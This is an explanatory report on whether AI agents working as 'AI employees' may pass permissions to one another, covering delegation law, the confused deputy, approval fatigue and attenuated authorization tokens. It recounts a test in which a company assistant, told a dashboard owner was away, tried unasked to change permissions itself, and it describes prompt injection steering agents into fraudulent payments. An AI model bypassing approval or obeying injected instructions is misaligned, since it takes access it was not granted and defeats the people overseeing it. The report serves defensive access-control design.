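# May an AI Employee Pass Its Permissions to Another? Recommendation, Delegated Authority and Accountability

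## What one AI employee can hand to another

An AI employee is an AI agent that an organisation has given a lasting role, with tasks, access to data and some power to act. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Organisations that run several agents let them send work to one another. Each agent's permissions, enforced by a computer system, determine which actions it may perform on which resources. An agent that hands over work might send only the work, leaving the receiver to act within its existing permissions, or it might also pass on some of its own. Engineers, standards groups and software vendors disagree about whether agents should be able to pass on permissions.

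The word "employee" comes from the vendors. The *Concept* page of Motion's manual describes its AI Employees as digital teammates with a defined role, clear responsibilities and the same context as the rest of the team. Motion's sales page for marketing agencies lists Chip, a sales representative that books introductory calls and updates customer records, and Dot, a recruiter that screens freelancers. Microsoft provides a special user account for "long-term digital employees" that have mailboxes, chat access and a place in HR systems. Such an account can join a group and inherit its permissions, but it can't hold a privileged administrator role.

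A chatbot with a single user acts when that person prompts it, usually through that person's own accounts, and the person reads the result. An AI employee may serve a whole team and keep its access from one job to the next. It may also start work with nobody watching. Motion's *Foundations* page distinguishes a manual mode, in which a user triggers the work, from an autonomous mode, in which the agent runs on a schedule or when a condition is met.

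### Five things that can pass between agents

Suppose three AI employees work under a human finance manager. Intake reads incoming invoices, Supplier Records keeps the file of suppliers and their bank details, and Payments pays the invoices. Payments may release up to $5,000 without approval. An invoice for $4,200 arrives with a request to change the supplier's bank details. The request may come from the supplier or a fraudster, and nothing in the message shows which.

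Intake can begin by sending Supplier Records the sender's address, the amount and the new account number. This information gives Supplier Records no new power, but sending it is still an action and may need its own permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it. Intake could exceed its authority by forwarding a supplier's bank details to an agent that should not see them.

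Intake can also add a recommendation, for instance that Supplier Records should accept the change because it looks genuine. A recommendation changes nothing until someone with authority decides on it. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that analysis and advice influence a decision, but a system exercises authority only when it performs an operation that commits resources or changes its surroundings.

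A task or request goes further, because it calls on the receiver to do something. After updating its file, Supplier Records can ask Payments to pay the invoice. Payments needs no new permission, because the $4,200 invoice is below its $5,000 limit. An invoice above that limit would still need approval, however urgently another agent asked. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a similar chain, in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs power over the bank account, so the permission to spend does not move with the request. The bookkeeper needs to confirm that the request it receives came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent needs to confirm that the request it receives came from an authorised bookkeeper.

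Payments could instead give Supplier Records permission to release this one payment. A second agent could then move money, and the bank's systems would accept its instruction. Payments would usually pass on the permission as a token, a digital credential that lists what its holder may do and that a service can check. It could pass on less than it holds, such as permission to pay $4,200 to this supplier, only today. Engineers call this attenuation.

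The last thing an AI employee can hand over is the right to pass a permission on. If Supplier Records could give its new payment permission to Intake, three agents would be able to pay, although the finance manager had chosen only one. The right to pass on a permission is separate from the right to use it, much as a tenant may hold a key without being allowed to copy it. Similarly, an administrator may be able to assign payment rights to others without having the right to make payments.

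Real systems often blur these categories. In another case from the O'Reilly article, a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a summarisation agent to summarise some recent transactions. By sending this task, the assistant in effect passes on its access, because the summarisation agent then works on customer records that no policy ever gave it access to. The article calls this a ghost permission.

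### Able to act, permitted to act, entitled to act

Permission is easy to confuse with capability, the technical means to do something. Payments has a connection to the bank and could submit a transfer of $50,000 if no control stopped it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorised to do with them. Bucci and Lu warn that where controls are missing, the distinction between capability and authority disappears, and the system acts to the limit of what it can do.

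The other idea is authority, the standing to decide or act for someone else. Zhou and Zhang use the word more loosely, as writers on computer security often do, to mean everything a program may access. Bucci and Lu mean the legitimate right to act, which comes from a role, a contract or the law. On their account, an automated system generates no authority of its own and can only exercise what a person or an organisation has granted, directly or through others.

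An AI employee can have permission to do something it has no authority to do. Suppose the request for new bank details is fraudulent and Payments sends $4,200 to the new account. The system permits the payment because it checks the amount, which is under $5,000, but Payments has no authority to make it, because the finance manager appointed it to settle the company's debts, not to pay strangers. Bucci and Lu trace gaps like this to the way technical systems represent authority. A credential can specify a class of actions that an agent may perform but omit the purposes and conditions that the person granting it had in mind. A human clerk might fill in what was left out or ask about it, but software can't be relied on to do either, so the wording of the grant matters more.

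Conversely, the finance manager may have the right to tell Supplier Records to pay an invoice, but the bank will still refuse the payment if nobody has given that agent permission to make it.

### Whose access the agent uses

Before an agent can pass on any access, it has to get some, and there are three common arrangements.

An agent may have its own identity, with its own permissions. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* page calls this autonomous access. Workday, which makes HR and finance software, calls it "ambient mode" in its administrator's guide (2026). In this mode, the agent performs tasks as itself, and the system checks the agent's own permissions.

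Alternatively, the agent may borrow a user's access. Microsoft calls this delegated access and Workday calls it delegate mode, and in both the system checks the user's rights. The advantage is that people can't use the agent to do anything they aren't allowed to do themselves. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), which explains a product that puts the company's Claude model into shared chat channels, gives two reasons why this arrangement doesn't work for teams. Agents now respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager steer one agent together, no single person's permissions are the right ones to borrow.

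Anthropic therefore gave Claude its own accounts, with a set of permissions for each channel. The drawback is that a channel member who has no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows Claude to. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary. It also plans to add an optional check, under which Claude would act only if both the channel's profile and the requester's permissions allowed it, so it evidently doesn't consider the gap harmless for every customer.

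The remaining arrangement is a shared account. Companies have long given software "service accounts", standing logins that belong to no person, and may be tempted to put several agents on one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says these accounts usually have long-lived credentials that developers embed in configuration files, and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It adds that agents make these accounts riskier because they choose actions based on inputs their developers never saw and can delegate to other agents. The O'Reilly article observes that when three agents share a service account, the logs cannot be used to tell their actions apart.

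A system can also combine these arrangements. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026) report on a working company system in which every call from an agent to an internal tool goes through one checkpoint. Some calls run as the user and some as a service account. In a third case, which they consider the subtle one, a user acts through a service account. The checkpoint then confirms that the user may use that account before attaching the account's credential, and it records both identities.

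In the invoice example, if Payments has its own identity, the $5,000 limit can apply to Payments directly. If it borrows the finance manager's access, it may be able to do whatever the manager can, unless another control limits it to $5,000. If all three agents share one account with payment rights, Intake can also pay without any agent passing it permission.

### Motion's two rules

Motion's manual contains two incompatible answers. According to its *Rules & Governance* page, an action that a user requests in chat runs under the permissions of the workspace, the shared area in which a team works, rather than the user's own. Likewise, under the *Connections & Access* page, all the AI Employees in a workspace share one connection to each outside service, and that connection may run on a shared service account or an administrator's account.

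Motion's *Permission & Access Control* page contradicts this. It gives AI Employees no permission level of their own. In chat they borrow the permissions of the person using them, and when they run automatically they borrow those of whoever set up the trigger. Motion's overview page, *Reference*, repeats the borrowing rule but still calls the agents "team-level users". None of these pages is dated, but the borrowing rule appears to be newer, so the workspace rule probably no longer applies. By November 2026 the address of the manual's index led to an error page on Motion's help site, so it is uncertain which rule is now in force.

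The change matters most when a junior clerk asks for something. Under the workspace rule, a clerk with no right to edit a project might have got an AI Employee to edit it. Under the borrowing rule the attempt fails, at least in chat. Automatic work can still use someone else's permissions. In Motion's example, Sarah sets up a skill (Motion's word for a task the agent can run), and it uses her permissions even when a colleague runs it. According to Motion's *Operating Rules & System Boundaries* page, a user approves each change in chat beforehand but approves automatic work only once, at set-up. If the finance manager set up an automatic payment run on these terms, each payment would go out under the manager's permissions, including payments the manager had never seen.

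Motion is stricter about letting agents pass on permissions. Its *Limitations & Restricted Operations* page says AI Employees cannot change anyone's role or permissions, including their own, even when they run under an administrator. But its *Permission & Access Control* page says an agent running under an administrator can manage team members. A customer would have to test whether a Motion agent can give others access.

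### The confused deputy

An agent can do harm with permissions that nobody passed on. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers later made the compiler collect statistics as well, and gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

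A program with valid permissions used them for someone who was not entitled to the result, so the user did not need to break into anything. Such a program is called a "confused deputy". Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write to the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home-directory permission and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use.

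His remedy was to have the user supply the permission together with the request. Instead of a file name, the user would give the compiler what computer scientists call a capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no such object to give. So in the best-known warning about misplaced authority, he recommends that programs pass permissions to one another, which is a problem for anyone who would forbid agents to do so.

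Unlike Hardy's compiler, language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. The attack works because models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

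The invoice can go wrong in this way. Intake can't edit bank details or make payments. It forwards the request, Supplier Records uses its own permission to enter the new account number, and Payments sends $4,200 to that account, which is well under its limit. If the request was fraudulent, the money has gone to the fraudster. No agent exceeded its permissions or gave any away, so a rule against passing permissions would not have prevented the loss.

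There are four main positions on how much agents should be able to hand over. Under the strictest, an agent may recommend or request a permission but never grant one. Under a more permissive view, it may pass on a permission narrower than its own. A third position is that agents should ask a central authorization server, the system that issues tokens, to decide at each handover what the receiver may do. The boldest proposal is to appoint AI managers with authority over other AI employees, including the authority to assign them permissions within limits that people have set.

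## The case that agents may recommend but never grant permissions

Under the strictest position, AI employees may share information, make recommendations and send one another work, but only people can create permissions. A person may do this directly, such as when the finance manager gives Payments the right to release up to $5,000. A person may also write a rule in advance, such as one that lets any agent in Intake's role read the invoice mailbox. An agent does the work it receives with the permissions it already has. If they aren't enough, it stops and asks a person for more. Motion's ban on AI Employees changing anyone's permissions is a commercial version of this position.

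The main advantage of letting only people grant permissions is that a company can learn what each agent is able to do by reading a list of grants, which stays accurate until a person changes it. If agents can pass permissions on, Intake could have only mailbox access today and gain payment rights tomorrow, depending on how a language model responds to email from strangers. A mistaken grant can also do more damage than a mistaken action. A single mistaken payment by Payments costs the company at most $5,000, but a mistaken grant lets a second agent make payments, perhaps many, until somebody notices.

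The ban only prevents agents from changing which of them can move money. An agent may still follow another's bad advice, and any agent can still become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its own permissions.

### A delegate may not delegate

The old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate may not delegate. The usual reasoning is that a person who appoints a delegate relies on that delegate's judgement and hasn't chosen anyone the delegate might pick. John Locke applied the idea to legislatures, arguing in a passage that *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* quotes that lawmakers hold their power from the people and so can't hand it to others. The maxim has never been absolute. A delegate can generally leave routine tasks that need no discretion to someone else, and the person who gave the authority can always permit further delegation.

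Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, a private agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. The appointing agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The law therefore allows subagents, but treats the power to appoint them as something the principal has to give. A company that adopts the strict position decides never to give that power to software.

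If agents may recommend but never grant permissions, it would be wise to put that rule in writing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a federal case from Texas about an agent with authority to recruit workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote location. That authority also covered housing and transport, because authority to do something includes whatever is proper, usual and necessary to do it. If AI employees usually finish their work by setting up helpers and giving them access, an instruction to "handle supplier payments" might include authority to do that too.

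The comparison with human agents is imperfect. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not. The American Law Institute also defines a subagent as a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) nevertheless sees a resemblance between subagents and the helpers that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create. It asks whether such helpers should have to report only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal. The differences arguably strengthen the case for banning AI agents from granting permissions. A principal can tolerate subagents partly because the agent who chose them must answer for them, but an AI employee can't pay compensation or lose its licence.

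### What the FCC handed to the states

The strict position depends on a line between advising and deciding, which American courts have had to draw for government agencies. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, considers *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) the most comprehensive attempt up to that time. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case.

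The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with new competitors. It left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts, after considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. For the switches that route calls for homes and small businesses, the FCC found that competitors would be impaired nationwide, mainly because technicians had to move each customer's line to a competitor's switch by hand. But the cost of moving lines varied from place to place, so the FCC let state regulators reach a different conclusion for their own markets, which they had almost unlimited freedom to define. Anyone who objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC didn't promise to give one.

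The court rejected the FCC's argument that it could hand over this power because Congress hadn't forbidden it. Federal officials may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates, but they need positive authorisation from Congress to delegate them to outsiders, and the court counted the states as outsiders. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that responsibility clearly stays with the agency when a subordinate decides, but that "lines of accountability may blur" when an outsider does, and that the outsider may pursue goals that differ from the agency's.

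Outsiders could still help in three ways. An agency could make its approval depend on theirs, as when the superintendent of a national seashore issued vehicle permits only to drivers who already had a permit from a neighbouring town. It could have them gather facts. It could also ask for their advice, provided it made the final decision itself and didn't "rubber-stamp" their recommendations.

Stephenson suggests that the FCC's plan might have survived if the states had sent reports with recommendations. Even if the FCC had accepted nearly all of them, it would have made an explicit decision each time, which the losing side could challenge. Under the strict position, much the same rule applies to AI employees. An agent may argue for a permission, but someone else has to approve it.

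Stephenson also says that requiring the less informed body to decide may lead to worse decisions. The FCC had chosen the states because they knew their local markets better, and the court gave that no weight. The court also did not explain how to tell when an agency has stopped taking advice and started rubber-stamping it.

### Subordinate or outsider?

An AI co-worker doesn't fit neatly into either of the court's categories. Because Supplier Records works for the same company and manager as Payments, it looks more like a subordinate than a state regulator, and the court presumed that delegation to subordinates was lawful. But Supplier Records is the manager's subordinate and only a colleague of Payments. The manager knows who has received what when granting it a permission directly, but may not find out if Payments grants the permission instead.

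The court's concern about accountability therefore applies less strongly. Outsiders can still hold the company responsible, but the manager may be unable to explain who was allowed to pay and why. Technical records may not help much, because current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether someone validly granted the authority behind it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The concern about conflicting goals depends on the agents involved. Two agents that one team set up under the same policies are probably less likely to have conflicting goals than a company's own agent and one that its supplier runs.

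The 2004 decision thus gives good support to a ban on passing permissions to another organisation's agents. Inside one company, it supports a milder rule, that the person in charge should know about each grant and be able to refuse it. Either way, the decision is only an analogy, because the court was interpreting a statute about a public agency, and a private company has more freedom to divide up its work.

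### Two steps, two holders

Accounting provides a stronger argument for a ban inside the company. Under separation of duties, no single party may complete every step of a sensitive transaction. If the clerk who edits suppliers' bank details can't release payments, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past a second person. In *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, Ashish Chandra, who runs the company GFF AI, wants to extend this rule to software. He writes that a company would rarely let a new employee both change supplier details and approve payments, and that even preparing a payment and releasing it should require different permissions.

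Passing permissions can undo the separation even when every agent stays within its own limits. Suppose Payments gives Supplier Records permission to pay this supplier $4,200, today only. The permission is narrow, but combined with those Supplier Records already has, it lets that agent enter a new account number and send money to it. Payments may be unable to check what other permissions Supplier Records holds. The finance manager can see the combination because she assigned both roles.

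However, separation of duties may protect less well among agents than among people. It works partly because the second person has independent judgement and something to lose. Two AI employees that run on the same language model may both accept the same forged invoice. A company that wants the full benefit would leave one step to a person, or add a fixed check such as a waiting period before the first payment to a new account.

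### An agent that can ask but not approve

Software can separate requesting a permission from granting it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala recalls testing a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself, although nobody had told it to.

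Vuppala then describes a design that would prevent this, using a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to view a customer's dashboard. Emily has signed in, which establishes her identity. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she may discover, and a policy check confirms that she works with that customer and may ask for viewing access. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action permitted, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. That authority expires if the assistant doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the assistant resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of opening a second request. A request for another dashboard, or for more than viewing access, needs a new confirmation.

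The assistant has no way to approve the request. A designated approver decides, and then a separate service makes the change, using a credential the assistant never sees. This service takes the details only from the stored record, not from the assistant. It also rechecks that Emily qualifies and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. If Emily says the owner is out and asks the assistant to let her in, the assistant may well try, but its connection can only look up access, so the application refuses. The attempt goes into a log that the assistant can't edit.

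Emily's confirmation would be worthless if the assistant could click the button for her. For riskier requests, Vuppala therefore wants something an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in credential stored on her device). He gives no figures on how well the whole design performs, but its strength is that it doesn't depend on the assistant's restraint, which had already failed in his own test. The same arrangement would work if an AI employee took Emily's place. Supplier Records could request permission to make a payment, and the finance manager would decide.

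### How often people say yes

Somebody has to read all these requests, and people who see too many stop paying attention, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. The best figures are for coding agents, many of which ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

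A rate that high could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a fake permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Reviewers in a real finance department may do better, but even if they refused three times as often, they would miss more than half of the dangerous requests.

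Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

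In law, someone who approves nearly every recommendation can still be the one who decides. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) concerned a private company that estimates the costs of a telephone subsidy fund for the FCC. Opponents complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court held it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, however freely given. It added that a high approval rate might mean that the two bodies had settled their differences beforehand, or that the company's task was too narrow to leave much to dispute. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* explains that the Court found no real delegation to a private party.

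This supports the strict position's claim that an agent which only recommends has received no power to decide. But a company that fears fraud also needs its reviewer to notice bad requests, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

### Approving fewer and larger things

Defenders of the ban can reply that a human must approve the creation of a permission, but not each use of it. The Payments agent can pay a hundred invoices without asking anyone, because the manager has already approved payments of that kind up to $5,000. If a company's agents constantly ask for new permissions, it has probably defined their roles badly.

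*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a hypothetical reviewer who receives five requests and reads each one with another who receives three hundred and approves a malicious one out of habit. In this example, more oversight gives a worse result. Chandra would reserve review for steps that could do serious harm or would be hard to correct. An agent might compare suppliers on its own, for example, but need approval to commit the company to an unfamiliar one. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets the automated check handle all his own coding, but he goes over each review the agent does for him of other people's code.

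Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with, but users don't approve them by reflex. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step.

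When people approve actions by class, they tend to draw the classes too widely. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Even a careful rule can go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, in which they found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, a rule that lets Supplier Records correct account numbers would allow a fraudulent change as well as the correction of a typing error.

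The success of the automated check is awkward for the strict position, since the check is a model, neither a person nor a fixed rule. The position's defenders can accept a check that only blocks some uses of permissions people have granted. A check that approved requests for new permissions would be software granting permissions, which they oppose, and they would have to explain why a tired person who catches one dangerous command in twenty should decide instead. Their best answer is that new permissions should be rare enough for the person not to be tired, and that a person can later be asked to justify the decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

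Requiring human approval also causes delays. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away when an agent has to ask before each command. An AI employee that finds at midnight that it lacks a permission may have to wait until morning.

### The invoice under the ban

How well the ban protects the $4,200 depends on how the finance manager has divided the work. If Supplier Records can change bank details by itself, the ban makes no difference, because the money can reach a fraudster without any agent passing on a permission.

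Suppose instead that Supplier Records can only file a request for the change, as the assistant did for Emily. Intake forwards the message with its recommendation. Supplier Records files the request, showing the old account number, the new one and the address the message came from, and Payments holds the invoice in the meantime. The manager phones the supplier on a number already in the file. If the supplier confirms the change, the manager approves it, a separate service updates the record, and Payments releases the $4,200 without further approval. If the supplier knows nothing about it, the old details stay.

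The manager has made one decision, at the step where the money could have been misdirected. A manager who gets two such requests a week can easily make a phone call for each, but one who gets fifty a day may stop calling and approve them with a click.

The ban looks less sensible when little is at stake. Suppose the supplier writes again to ask when the money will arrive. Intake could answer if Payments let it see the status of that invoice for an hour, but Payments can't do so under the strict position. Instead, Payments can send the answer itself, or Intake can wait for the manager to approve the access.

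## The case for passing on a narrower permission

Payments can see whether the $4,200 invoice has gone out, and little could go wrong if Intake could see that too for an hour. A less strict position would let Payments grant that access, because it allows an agent to pass on all or part of any permission it holds, but nothing more. A finance manager who sets the first permission therefore also sets the most that any later agent can do with it.

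One argument for letting agents pass on narrower permissions is that they otherwise end up with too much access. A job with several steps needs several kinds of access, and if the agents can't divide that access among themselves, each tends to get enough for the whole job. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, warns that an agent can then use the excess because it follows a hidden instruction, its model makes a mistake or it has been hacked.

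The other argument comes from Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which the permission comes with the request. If Supplier Records had no standing right to edit bank details and needed a permission from whoever asked, Intake would have none to send, so forwarding the fraudster's email would not change the details. Niyikiza applies this idea to agents, which would work under a token that the requester creates for each task. The token still has to be narrow, because a fraudster could steer an agent whose token covers ten suppliers towards the wrong one.

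### DeepMind's rules for granting permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal from February, makes narrowing part of a wider set of rules. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could have standing permissions, based for instance on its membership of an organisation or a safety certificate. In fields such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task required it and only until the task ended. Some of these grants would also need approval from a person or another third party.

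An agent that delegates part of its task would be allowed to pass on only the permissions that part requires. These should specify operations as well as resources, such as reading certain rows of a database. An attacker who took over the last agent in a chain would then gain little.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. They treat the right to pass on a permission separately from the right to use it, because an agent can be good at a job without being able to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. Payments might pay invoices reliably and still be a poor judge of whether Supplier Records should pay one. Before such an agent delegates, it may need an external verifier, a third party that checks the plan and approves the transfer. The proposal doesn't settle who or what the verifier would be. If it were another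 language model, the same forged invoice might fool it too.

Common tools don't yet support much of this. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. They suggest adding tokens that an agent could restrict, for example to reading a single project folder, before passing them on. They would base these tokens on macaroons or a later design called Biscuit.

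### Narrowing a token without asking its issuer

In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict but nobody can loosen. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Recovering the key from the code is impractical.

The service that issues a macaroon hashes the token's identifier with a secret key and attaches the resulting code. A holder who wants to pass on a narrower permission adds a restriction, such as "only this invoice". The holder hashes the restriction, using the existing code as the key, and replaces the old code with the new one. The receiver can add more restrictions but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier code it never received. When someone presents the macaroon, the service repeats these steps from its secret key and checks that the final code matches. It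 then checks that the request obeys every restriction.

Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that any service that checks macaroons must hold the secret key that creates them, so it could also forge them. Niyikiza adds that macaroons don't require users to prove they are the rightful holders, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Agents' tokens can pass through messages and tool results that other programs can read, which makes theft easier.

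Niyikiza's design fixes both problems with pairs of keys. Each agent signs with a private key that it keeps to itself, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company's authorization server starts the chain. Suppose it gives Payments a token that allows payments of up to $5,000 and expires at 1 p.m. The token contains Payments' public key, and the server signs it. To let Supplier Records make one payment, Payments then creates a second token as follows:

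1. It gives the token a new identifier and an expiry time no later than 1 p.m.
2. It chooses which tools to include, taking them only from its own token, and sets limits at least as tight as its own. Here it allows a payment of $4,200 to this supplier.
3. It raises the count of handovers by one and sets a maximum for the chain, which can't be higher than the maximum in its own token.
4. It adds a hash of its own token, which works like a fingerprint and ties the new token to that one.
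5. It inserts Supplier Records' public key and signs the result with its own private key.

Payments never needs to contact the authorization server. Supplier Records sends the bank both tokens along with a signed payment instruction. The bank needs only the server's public key, which it already has. It uses that key to check the signature on the first token, then uses Payments' public key, which is inside the first token, to check the signature on the second. When the bank compares the two tokens, the fingerprint must match, the handover count must have risen by exactly one without passing the maximum, and the second token must not expire later than the first or allow anything the first does not. Finally, the bank checks that Supplier Records signed the instruction and that the instruction fits the second token. If any check fails, the bank refuses to pay.

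If Supplier Records changes the $4,200 in its token to $6,000, Payments' signature no longer matches. If Payments signs a token for $6,000, the signature is valid, but the bank refuses because the amount exceeds the $5,000 in the first token. When Payments holds similar tokens for two different jobs, somebody could attach the new token to the wrong earlier token if there were no fingerprint, and the records would then link the payment to an unrelated job.

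The bank can make these comparisons because the limits are simple. A narrower permission can lower a maximum, remove entries from a list of permitted values or add entries to a list of forbidden ones. The first version of the draft, in March, also allowed text patterns and short expressions as limits. The current version leaves those to extensions and keeps only limits that any two programs should compare in the same way.

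For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, Niyikiza also requires services to record the instructions they have already accepted, because somebody who copied a signed instruction could submit it again within about a minute. The bank can check the chain of tokens without contacting anyone, but it still has to keep this record.

Payments can also limit further handovers by setting a maximum number. If it sets the maximum to the current count, Supplier Records can use the permission but can't pass it on. It is harder to let an agent pass on a permission without being able to use it. Niyikiza's March version had separate tokens for delegating and for acting, so a company could have let an agent hand out payment permissions without being able to pay anyone. The current version has one kind of token, and an agent that can pass on a payment permission can also use it, unless the company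 adds a rule of its own. This falls short of the meta-permissions that Tomašev and colleagues want.

Niyikiza's draft is still far from being a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and Niyikiza submitted this one as an individual. The current version is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December unless a new version replaces it. No IETF working group had adopted it by October. Niyikiza has asked the group responsible for OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, whether it considers the problem part of its work. Niyikiza's employer, Tenuo, has software that implements the draft. Automated checks of the narrowing rules have found no counterexample with up to eight limits and eight values, and further verification is under way. Asor published a similar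 draft in September and intends the two to converge.

### What the receiver ends up with

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a study from Huawei's research centre in Germany, describes six types of delegation. Full delegation would let Supplier Records do everything Payments can. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as payments to one supplier. Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent is running inside the company's network. Temporal delegation is a conditional delegation whose condition is a time limit. Depth-bounded delegation allows a fixed number of further handovers, which may be zero. Group delegation takes effect only when several parties approve it, such as two out of three managers.

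A company can combine these types. The permission that Payments gave Supplier Records was scoped, temporal and depth-bounded. Supporters of narrowing disagree about whether an agent may pass on all the permissions it holds. Tomašev and colleagues would forbid it, whereas Niyikiza allows it because an identical copy is no broader than the original.

Ibrahim and Li also point out that narrowing requires a way to determine which of two permissions is smaller, and that the method depends on the field. Any system can compare $4,200 with $5,000. But someone at the company has to decide whether "update supplier details" includes bank details before software can check whether one permission fits inside another.

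In Niyikiza's draft, the bank compares the new token only with the one it came from. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also takes the receiver's role into account. The receiver gets the intersection of what the sender holds and what its own role allows:

scope(receiver) = scope(sender) ∩ role(receiver)

Muruaga applies this intersection separately to resources, actions and classes of data. Each scope also lists forbidden combinations of actions. Muruaga adds these lists together instead of intersecting them, so a restriction in either scope still applies. Amounts and times follow the same logic. Under Niyikiza's rules, a new token cannot raise a maximum or extend an expiry time. Where there are two limits, the lower amount or earlier time applies.

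Suppose Payments may read invoices and release payments, and Supplier Records' role allows it to read invoices and edit supplier records. They share only the ability to read invoices, so Payments can let Supplier Records read the invoice but can't let it release payment, however narrow the permission. By the same rule, Payments could let Intake look up the invoice's status for an hour if Intake's role includes reading invoices.

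Now suppose the finance manager wants Supplier Records to be able to stand in for Payments, and extends its role to cover payments of up to $4,500 until 3 p.m. The result is different:

| | Payments' permission | Supplier Records' role | Most that Supplier Records can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read invoices, release payments | Read invoices, edit supplier records, release payments | Read invoices, release payments |
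| Largest payment | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Expires | 1 p.m. | 3 p.m. | 1 p.m. |

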